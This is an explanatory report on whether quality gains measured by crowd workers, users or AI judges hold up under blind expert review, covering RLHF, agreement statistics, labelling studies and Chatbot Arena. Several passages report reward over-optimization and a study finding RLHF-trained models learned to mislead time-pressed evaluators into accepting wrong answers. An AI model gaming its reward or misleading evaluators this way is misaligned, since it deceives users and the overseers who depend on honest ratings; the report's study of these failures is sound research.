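# When quality gains from cheap crowd or AI feedback hold up under expert review

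## Cheap feedback, expert review and what it means for a gain to hold

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need judgments of what their models write. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so a person or another program has to read two answers and decide which is better. Crowd workers paid by the hour, ordinary users and AI models supply cheap feedback. Physicians, professional translators and working scientists supply expert review, preferably without knowing which system wrote each answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of one from an AI model at under a cent.

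With gaps that large, developers will use cheap feedback whenever it is good enough for their purposes. The risk is that cheap raters will rate a model higher when it hasn't improved in any other way. A gain holds if it still shows up when assessed by people or measurements that had no part in producing it.

### From preference labels to a trained model

Feedback usually comes as a preference label, a record of which of two or more outputs a rater judged better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such labels. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

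From many labels of this kind developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Most reward models are language models with the final layer swapped for one that produces a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own.

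The model that will answer users starts as a supervised baseline, a model fine-tuned on example answers. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from the baseline's. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and RLAIF when an AI model does. Researchers have compared the two in summarization and dialogue.

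### Measuring a system and training one

Cheap feedback is also used to compare finished systems. Raters see two models' answers to the same prompt, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the statistics are the same as in training, and it is easy to move from one use to the other without noticing. According to Lambert, AI feedback plays a far larger part in evaluation than in training.

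A bad judgment used for measurement misleads whoever reads the result but leaves the model unchanged, whereas one used for training becomes part of the target. Liu and colleagues explain why a reward model that is accurate on average gives little protection during training. Its score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus some error, and those errors may be small over an ordinary batch of answers. But the training algorithm searches for the highest-scoring answers, which include those whose quality the reward model most overstates. As the search proceeds, the model being trained also begins to write answers unlike any the raters saw, where the scores are least reliable.

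Over-optimization is training a model past the point where a rising reward still reflects rising quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people wanted.

He illustrates this with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference labels in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. At around 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This design catches quirks of a single reward model but would miss a mistake common to the raters, since both halves of the data would contain it and both scores would rise together.

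### Near parity with ChatGPT, according to the crowd

The best-known warning about cheap feedback concerns measurement. It dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, so the models involved are now several generations old. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own copies, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from roughly 90,000 examples of conversations and answers available online. They then showed 71 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk unlabelled pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a copy. Each of the 255 prompts received three ratings, and the majority decided the result.

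The crowd rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 before imitation to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on general knowledge and coding tests did not improve either.

The style had changed. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without specialist knowledge or much time took confident, well-organized answers for correct ones. When they used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd's.

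The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than it looks. The crowd judged responses to 255 general requests, while the benchmarks used other questions, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 255 verdicts a specialist would have overturned. Some of the crowd's approval was also deserved, because the copies stayed on task where models without imitation training often did not, and their output was less toxic. Training a copy only on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling Natural Questions even raised its knowledge score from 20 to 27. The study does establish that a high win rate among crowd workers can coexist with no gain, or a loss, in factual accuracy.

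### Three tests of rising strictness

The least demanding test of a gain is to use new raters of the same kind. These can be crowd workers who labelled none of the training data, or a judge model (an AI model that scores or compares outputs) other than the one that supplied the reward. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the original raters' personal tastes, luck, or a flaw in one reward model. The ChatGPT copies would likely have passed this test, since the crowd and GPT-4 agreed about them.

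Independent benchmarks are harder to pass because an answer key or a set of software tests determines what is correct, regardless of how the prose reads. The copies failed on these benchmarks. But benchmarks are narrow, so a model may become clearer, more polite and better at following instructions without scoring higher. An unchanged score doesn't show that such gains are illusory. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, went through both of these tests.

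In blind expert review, people with professional training or long practice compare outputs on the task itself, without knowing where the outputs came from. They can weigh qualities that a benchmark leaves out and notice errors that a layperson would miss. That makes expert review the strictest of the three in most fields, but there are exceptions. For example, an answer key is more reliable than a rushed mathematician for checking a sum with one right answer. Experts also have their own tastes, and a smooth style may sway them too.

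### Agreement, kappa and the expert ceiling

Many studies don't evaluate trained models and only test whether cheap raters give the same labels as experts. The agreement rate is the share of items to which two raters, or two kinds of rater, give the same label. It overstates how well raters do when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each mark 90% of answers as acceptable at random, without reading them, they will still agree on 82% of the answers on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

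Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If the two raters above agreed on 85% of answers, their kappa would be 0.17. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used.

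The rate at which experts agree with one another is the expert ceiling. If specialists match each other on 75% of comparisons, a crowd worker who matches a specialist on 73% is doing nearly as well as another specialist would. The same 73% would be a poor result if specialists matched each other on 95%.

The ceiling has to come from the same kind of comparison as the cheap rater's score, though. If experts are each independently right on 85% of two-way choices, any two of them agree 74.5% of the time. A cheap rater of equal skill agrees with the majority verdict of three such experts about 81% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than its members do. Comparing the 81% with the 74.5% makes the cheap rater seem better than the experts, when the two are equally good.

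*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) offers a measure that avoids this problem, called rater equivalence. It is the number of human raters whose combined labels would do as well as the machine's. The method simulates the human panels by assuming that raters err independently, and its results depend heavily on that assumption.

### Random error and shared error

The obvious way to reduce errors in cheap labels is to buy several for each item and take a majority vote. The mathematics dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, applies to majority votes between two options by competent, independent voters. If five such voters rate whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. That total combines the cases where exactly three are right (31%),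 four are right (36%) and all five are right (17%). With twenty-five such raters, the majority would be right 98% of the time. Five cheap raters would therefore match a specialist who is right 84% of the time working alone, probably for less money.

Adding raters makes the verdict worse when the answer contains a flaw that most laypeople miss, such as an invented statistic or a drug dose that only a pharmacist would question. If each rater is right 30% of the time, then by the same calculation a majority of five is right 16% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five is right 2% of the time.

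Averaging removes random errors, which differ from rater to rater because of inattention or a misread sentence, but it preserves or even reinforces errors that raters share. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires that no common cause stand between the truth and the votes. Jurors who have all heard the same testimony violate this assumption, as do raters who have all read the same persuasive paragraph.

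Agreement among the raters does not reveal this. Two independent raters agree on 58% of items (0.49 + 0.09) whether each is right 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Telling the good panel from the bad one requires an answer key or an outside expert.

The 30% figure is within the range found in experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 46.7% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to a training setup that cut off most of the text the questions were about. With the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they re-ran, though they did not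 repeat the human study.

AI raters have this problem too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option. The models are old and the exam tested answering rather than judging, but a panel of several AI judges clearly shouldn't be counted as several independent votes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise (random error, in this report's terms) and low in bias (shared error), and that AI data are the reverse. That seems right as a tendency, but human raters can share errors too. Taking a majority vote of three did not correct the misjudgment of the crowd workers who admired the ChatGPT copies.

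Most real batches of answers contain both kinds of difficulty. Say that 80% are plain cases, on which each rater is right 70% of the time, and 20% hide a flaw, on which each is right 30% of the time. One rater then gets 62% of the batch right, and a majority of five gets 70%. Adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. That may be good enough for choosing between two finished systems. But training changes the batch, because answers with well-hidden flaws earn reward and the model learns to write more of them. Once they make up half of the output, the majority of five is right exactly half the time, even though the raters are as skilled as before.

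## Text labelling tasks in which non-experts or AI models match experts

The clearest successes of cheap raters come from text labelling, where the rater puts a passage into a category or gives it a number. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by buying new labels from Mechanical Turk workers for five tasks that already had reference labels, mostly from experts. They collected ten labels for every item and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, about a tenth of a cent each.

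### Five tasks from 2008

In one task, workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for its overall positive or negative tone. In another, they rated how similar two words are, with pairs ranging from "boy" and "lad" to "noon" and "string". In a textual entailment task, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". They also decided which of two events in a news text happened first, and whether "president" in a paragraph meant the head of a company, the US president or another country's president.

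| Task | Items | Ten workers' combined labels against the reference | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 100 | correlation 0.69 | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Word similarity | 30 | correlation 0.952 | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 89.7% correct | experts agree on 91% to 96% |
| Order of events | 462 | 94% correct | no expert figure for this version |
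| Meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

Only the headline task shows how many workers equal one expert. Six experts had rated the headlines, and Snow and colleagues correlated each expert's ratings with the average of the other five. They then correlated the averaged ratings of one worker, two workers and so on with the same groups of five experts, which makes the comparison fair. Two workers were enough to equal an expert on anger, disgust and sadness. Overall tone took five workers, joy seven and surprise nine. On fear, ten workers fell just short, with a correlation of 0.69 against the experts' 0.71. Averaged over all seven ratings, four workers equalled one expert.

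The other four tasks have no such number. Ten workers came very close to the earlier result on word similarity, but on entailment they scored below the range of agreement among experts.

Workers identified the meaning of "president" in 177 items, and their majority answer differed from the reference label once. That item was about the Egyptian president, but the reference label was for the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed with it.

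Snow and colleagues also found a way to get more out of the same workers. Some people say "yes" too readily and others hardly ever do, so a plain majority vote wastes information. Their correction starts by having each worker label some items whose expert label is known. From these items they estimate how often the worker gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". The votes on a new item then combine as follows:

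log-odds of "yes" = log(prior odds) + sum over workers of log [P(worker's answer if truth is yes) / P(worker's answer if truth is no)]

If a worker answers "yes" on 90% of the items where "yes" is correct, but also on 60% of those where it is wrong, her "yes" is weak evidence and gets a weight of log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. Her "no" gets log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, the same as a "no" from a worker who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of item. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has their vote reversed.

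The correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on entailment and 3.4 points on the order of events, across panels of two to ten workers. It adjusts for habits that a worker shows throughout a task, and in principle it could adjust for a habit that all workers share. But it can't correct the label on an item that misleads nearly everyone, because it weights workers by their average record, and the trusted workers get that item wrong too.

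A small training experiment was consistent with the agreement figures. Snow and colleagues built a simple program that predicts a headline's emotions from its words, and trained it on different sets of labels for 100 headlines. When trained on one expert's labels, its predictions correlated with the other experts' ratings at 0.12. The correlation was 0.14 with one worker label per item and 0.19 with ten. They suggest that even a single set of worker labels did better because it mixed several people's habits, while the expert's labels all reflected one person's. All three correlations are low, though, so this is weak evidence about training.

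### Lay groups and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) covers a task in which, unlike in most of these tasks, workers did not have everything they needed on the screen. Three professional fact-checkers each researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out as candidates for fact-checking. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines. Half of them also saw the publisher's name. Each rating took them 36 seconds on average.

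The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When the publisher's name was visible, the average rating of eight lay raters, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve lay raters to reach a correlation that was not significantly lower. With 22 lay raters and the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among the fact-checkers. A group of ten lay raters cost about $0.90 per article.

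Allen and colleagues conclude that a small lay group can match the performance of fact-checkers. The lay group's 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while the fact-checkers' 0.62 is between individuals, so the higher figure doesn't show that lay groups beat fact-checkers. A fourth fact-checker as good as the others would correlate with their average at about 0.72, which is 0.62 divided by the square root of (1 + 2 × 0.62)/3. Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists rate the articles, and their average correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81. A lay group of 22 therefore comes close to one fact-checker but falls well short of a panel.

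Experts found this task hard too, and all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of the articles. Among those articles, a lay group of 26 rated a true article higher than one with any other verdict at least 90% of the time. Where the fact-checkers disagreed, that fell to between 74% and 78%. But nobody knows in advance which articles fact-checkers will agree on, so a developer can't use their agreement to decide which lay ratings to trust.

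### Crowd unanimity as a signal

Agreement among crowd workers can be measured before an expert reviews any labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared this agreement with an expert's labels on German comments under political parties' TikTok videos. The raters had to decide whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, distinguishing hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy. Six crowd workers who had passed a screening test supplied the crowd labels. For 1,200 of the comments, either three or all six workers voted, and the majority decided the label.

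An expert then relabelled 120 of these comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% (a kappa of 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it had split. An expert who read only the split comments would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If three independent raters are each right 75% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right 96% of the time and their two-to-one verdicts only 75%, no better than one person's. Those figures are close to the observed ones. However, such raters would be unanimous on just 44% of items, and this crowd was unanimous on 68% of the expert's sample, probably because some comments are much easier than others and workers tend to agree on the easy ones. Agreement between pairs of workers ranged from 56% on comments about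 violent crime to 95% on those cheering on the AfD, a far-right party.

Agreement among raters, even when unanimous, doesn't show whether a crowd can do the task, so an expert has to check a sample that includes unanimous items. If the expert finds those labels correct, the developer can keep the unanimous labels and send the items raters disagreed on to specialists.

One expert is enough to find a large problem with the unanimous labels, but three disagreements in 81 are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 90% to 99%. The 71.8% agreement on split comments is harder to interpret because, without a second expert, we don't know how often experts would agree on them. The crowd may have been wrong on the 11 comments where it disagreed with the expert, or two experts might also have disagreed on them. The fact-checkers' disagreements make the second explanation plausible.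 The expert answered the same two questions as the crowd, so the check tests how well the workers applied a definition, not whether the definition was right.

The same expert agreed with 75.8% of the labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, the model had marked a comment as hostile and the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, the model repeatedly treated vague comments as being about immigrants and support for stricter policy as hostility. Because the errors were so heavily in one direction, averaging over repeated runs would leave most of them in place.

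AI labels could still be the better purchase for training. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to label the whole pool for $28, and trained classifiers on 24,774 of those labels. On three of four underlying language models, these classifiers beat ones trained on 3,800 crowd labels that cost $316, judged by agreement with the crowd's majority on comments neither classifier had seen. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were about even, so much of the advantage came from volume. The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on crowd labels. That matters to a platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators.

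### Where judge models do better than crowds

On some tasks, though, AI raters agree with experts much better than crowds do. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, sampled 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions for raters, for 21 questions in all. Three communication specialists, all members of the research team, answered every question. Between one and eleven crowd workers had also rated each conversation.

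The measure was weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The median over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. The model's slight lead over the experts means little, because it was compared with their median rating, which is steadier than a single expert's. The model also had help that most of the crowd lacked, since its prompt was built on the team's own account of empathic communication and included three examples scored by experts.

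Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One worker agreed, but others read it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more. Adding more workers could resolve disagreements like this, but it wouldn't correct their general tendency to give higher ratings than the experts.

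Yet the experts may not be the right standard here. On six of the nine questions in one collection, the crowd's ratings agreed better than the experts' with those of the people who had asked for support (a median of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support seekers were simply being polite. Still, the crowd may be the better panel for judging how a message feels to the person who receives it.

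Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined a case where people might feel supported without being well served. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and classified whether the answers soothed the writer, reframed the situation, or endorsed the writer's own account of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement is the worrying category because it can harden a distressed person's view of events. Two clinically trained raters coded 60 of the answers. Ninety-four lay raters, about three per answer, and two judge models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged a set of 90 that included those 60.

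The judge models' weighted kappas with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across the three behaviours. The lay raters' average had kappas of 0.53 on soothing, 0.51 on reframing and 0.41 on endorsement. A majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts marked, although they rarely saw endorsement where both experts saw none. Lay raters also found answers in a friend's voice about as helpful as answers in a therapist's voice, even though the friend's answers endorsed more and reframed less.

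The title's claim that users can't see endorsement is a bit strong for these data. With 30 cases, the true detection rate could be from 42% to 75%. The two experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, about the same as their agreement with the lay average. On soothing, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.80, and the lay raters' agreement with them was further below that.

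The crowd did far worse in the third case, judging the quality of summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 news summaries by 16 programs. Three people with a background in summarization research and five crowd workers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance (the choice of content), consistency (agreement with the source article) and fluency (the quality of individual sentences). Haldar and colleagues compared each source of scores with the experts' median using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

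| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 |

The judge models seem to have failed on fluency mostly because they used the rating scale differently from the experts. The experts' median score was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the models usually gave lower scores. The models were instructed to mark down formatting and capitalization errors, and the summaries are all in lower case. When Haldar and colleagues compared only the rankings of the summaries, each model's ranking had a modest positive correlation with the experts' (0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5).

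A difference in scale may also explain some of the crowd's −0.35 agreement with experts on consistency, where experts gave mostly high marks and the crowd's scores were more spread out. This explanation is less convincing for coherence, where experts used more of the scale and the crowd's agreement with them was still close to zero.

The crowd's failures on summaries and on emotional support need different remedies. The summary workers agreed with one another reasonably well, with an alpha of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts before they corrected their ratings in a second round. Since the workers agreed poorly with the experts, they probably shared an error, which adding more workers wouldn't fix. The lay raters of emotional support hardly agreed about endorsement. The reliability of a single rater was 0.08, where 1 is perfect, which implies about 0.21 for the average of three raters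 and 0.47 for the average of ten. Their errors look largely random, so a bigger panel might well have helped.

### What separates the tasks

Clear categories, such as "before or after" or the meaning of "president", help because they leave little to interpret. In the empathy study, experts agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions or gave advice (0.69 to 0.77), but poorly on whether the supporter showed understanding (0.29 to 0.43). Across the 21 questions, the experts' agreement with one another correlated at 0.67 with the model's agreement with them, but at only 0.17 with the crowd's. The judge model thus tended to do well on clear questions, but clarity was not enough for the crowd.

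Developers can sometimes make a category clearer by splitting it into separate questions. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten workers directly whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.175. They then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, separately, whether it portrayed them negatively. Krippendorff's alpha in the next pilot was 0.49, but the workers were new and had passed a screening test, so the change in questions may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.2 gives a cleaner comparison because the model and the comments stayed the same. On comments about welfare and economic competition, it flagged 29 percentage points more than the humans did when asked one question, and less than one point more when asked two. The split didn't solve the problem for comments about border control, and every AI variant flagged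 far more of them than the crowd did.

Whether non-experts match experts also depends on whether they can see the error in the text. An entailment item shows both sentences side by side, but to check a summary's consistency, a worker has to read the article and compare it with the summary claim by claim, which is slow work for someone paid by the task. Endorsement is visible in the text, but a reader who finds it natural for a friend to take your side may not notice it.

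The fact-checking result looks like an exception, since a headline doesn't contain the evidence against it. The lay raters presumably relied on indirect cues, such as how plausible the claim sounded, and they did slightly better when they could see the publisher. Such cues are useful as long as they correlate with accuracy. In the ChatGPT imitation study, a confident style no longer correlated with accuracy, and it misled the crowd.

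Finally, lay raters need to be able to tell the criteria apart. In SummEval, the crowd's scores on different criteria agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the experts. The workers were in effect giving one overall verdict four times. The judge models, at 0.10 and 0.06, separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, though they grouped them differently. An overall impression can still be useful. In one of the empathy collections, ratings by experts overlapped heavily on eight of nine questions, and the experts still agreed with one another fairly well. But an overall impression becomes a problem when a summary can read smoothly and still misreport its source, because a single verdict can't record both.

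The size and selection of the crowd confound these comparisons. Snow and colleagues had ten labels per item, and Hakimi and colleagues screened their workers, while some of the empathy ratings came from a single person. Training alone didn't close the gap in the empathy ratings. Workers for one of the empathy datasets had up to an hour of training, but when they rated whether a supporter explored the other person's experience, their agreement with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts.

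## User votes on chatbots checked against expert votes

Votes on chatbots compare open-ended answers to requests that users choose, whereas a labelling task has a fixed question and a short list of permitted answers. On Chatbot Arena, a free website that began collecting votes in April 2023, visitors type in any request and read answers from two unnamed models side by side. They vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learn which models they were comparing. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a public leaderboard. The formula gives each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each answer. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The voters were unpaid, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models.

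To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, voted on the same comparisons without knowing which model was which. They looked up factual claims with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. Users agreed with the experts on 72.8% to 83.1% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the comparisons with Llama and 79.4% of those with GPT-3.5.

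Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to requests with no single best answer. In one battle, the user pasted in a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option with an explanation, so the choice depends on how much the reader wants to know. Chiang and colleagues attribute the users' further shortfall of 5 to 10 points mainly to users making mistakes or missing factual errors. That is plausible, since the experts were told to check facts and the users had no instructions. But the shortfall comes almost entirely from the Llama battles, where users matched the experts 75% of the time on average. In the GPT-3.5 battles, users matched the experts about as often as the experts matched each other (78% against 79%).

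### Two lopsided match-ups

GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both match-ups. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81% of battles according to users and 89% and 87% according to the two experts. Raters who favour the same model this heavily will often agree by chance. The table shows the observed agreement beside the chance agreement, calculated here from the published win rates, assuming every verdict named a winner.

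| Raters compared | Llama-2-13B: observed | Llama-2-13B: by chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo: observed | GPT-3.5-Turbo: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, users matched the first expert no more often than expected by chance. Someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time would have matched that expert in 89% of the battles. Users didn't know the models' names, so their preference for GPT-4-Turbo was a real judgment, and the experts shared it. But the re-vote is weak evidence that users could identify the battles in which the weaker model did better. The sample is also small, so each observed figure could be off by five points or more.

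A wide gap in quality between two models raises agreement partly because more battles have one plainly better answer. It also raises chance agreement, which is about 75% when both raters favour the stronger model 85% of the time and 50.5% when both favour it 55% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, likewise found that GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between two models' win rates widened.

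### Why rankings can agree better than single votes

Most leaderboard readers care about the order of the models, not individual votes. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) compared users with experts on both, using Chatbot Arena battles in which users had uploaded an image. They sampled five English-language battles for each pair of models and had four PhD students vote on them, which gave 516 expert labels. Model scores computed from these labels correlated at 0.88 with scores from users' votes.

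Agreement on individual battles was lower. Three experts labelled 100 battles. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. The sample is too small for either gap to establish that users did worse.

Users and experts can agree more on how models rank than on individual votes, because errors on single votes may cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 65% of comparisons, and a user's vote matches the experts' verdict 75% of the time, whichever model the experts preferred. A then gets 57.5% of the users' votes (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). This lead is smaller than A's lead among experts, but over 1,000 votes it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

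Now suppose that B writes longer answers and users like length. Users wrongly choose B in 30% of the battles that A should have won, but wrongly choose A in only 10% of those that B should have won. They now agree with the experts on 77% of battles, more than before, yet B wins with 51% of the vote. As with other shared errors, collecting more votes wouldn't help. The accuracy of a leaderboard therefore depends less on how many votes are wrong than on whether the wrong votes favour a particular model.

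Disagreements between individual voters also tend to cancel out among experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), specialists compared research ideas written by AI models and agreed on the better idea overall in only 56.8% of battles, with a tie counted as half a vote for each side. Even so, leaderboards rebuilt from random halves of the specialists correlated at 0.98 with the full leaderboard. The correlation is inflated because each half was part of the full set, and splitting the specialists can't reveal a taste they all share.

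Evidence suggests that users' errors favour some models. Chou and colleagues found that longer answers won more votes, especially when users asked for a caption. They believe InternVL2, the highest-ranked open model, owes much of its position to its style. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite sources. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning nearly as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

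Researchers voted differently on *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature that recruited 102 published researchers as voters. Answers with supporting citations did better there (0.16), and answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones did worse by the same amount. The two sites had different questions and models, and both results are correlations, but they fit the view that lay users notice whether an answer has citations, while researchers also notice whether the citations support it.

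### Closely matched models

The correlation of 0.88 in VisionArena is also partly due to the wide range of models, which ran from the best commercial systems of 2024 to much weaker open ones. If all of the disagreement came from noise of a fixed size, models half as spread out would have given a correlation of about 0.68.

Differences between models now seem to explain little of why one answer is better than another. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that differences between the models' average scores account for 9% of the variance in judged scores in Arena data. Suppose experts would prefer one model to another 52% of the time. If users agree with the experts on 75% of comparisons, whichever model the experts prefer, the better model gets 51% of the users' votes. It would take about 9,600 user votes to establish that this model is ahead, compared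 with about 2,400 expert votes.

Errors that favour one model are more likely to change a ranking than evenly spread ones. If a preference for length or formatting moves two votes in every hundred to the weaker of two closely matched models, it can reverse their order. In the Chatbot Arena check, users put GPT-4-Turbo's win rate 6 to 13 points below the experts' figures, but the ranking held because the model was so far ahead. With a smaller gap between the models, those errors would shrink if they were evenly spread, but might not if they came from a preference for the other model's style.

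According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change the top model on most of the platforms that researchers tested. The scoring formula assumes that a given lead in score means the same odds of winning for any two models, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that on Chatbot Arena the odds also depend on how similar the two models' answers are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Arena users have raised their standards over time. If so, the expert checks of 2024 examined votes from more lenient users.

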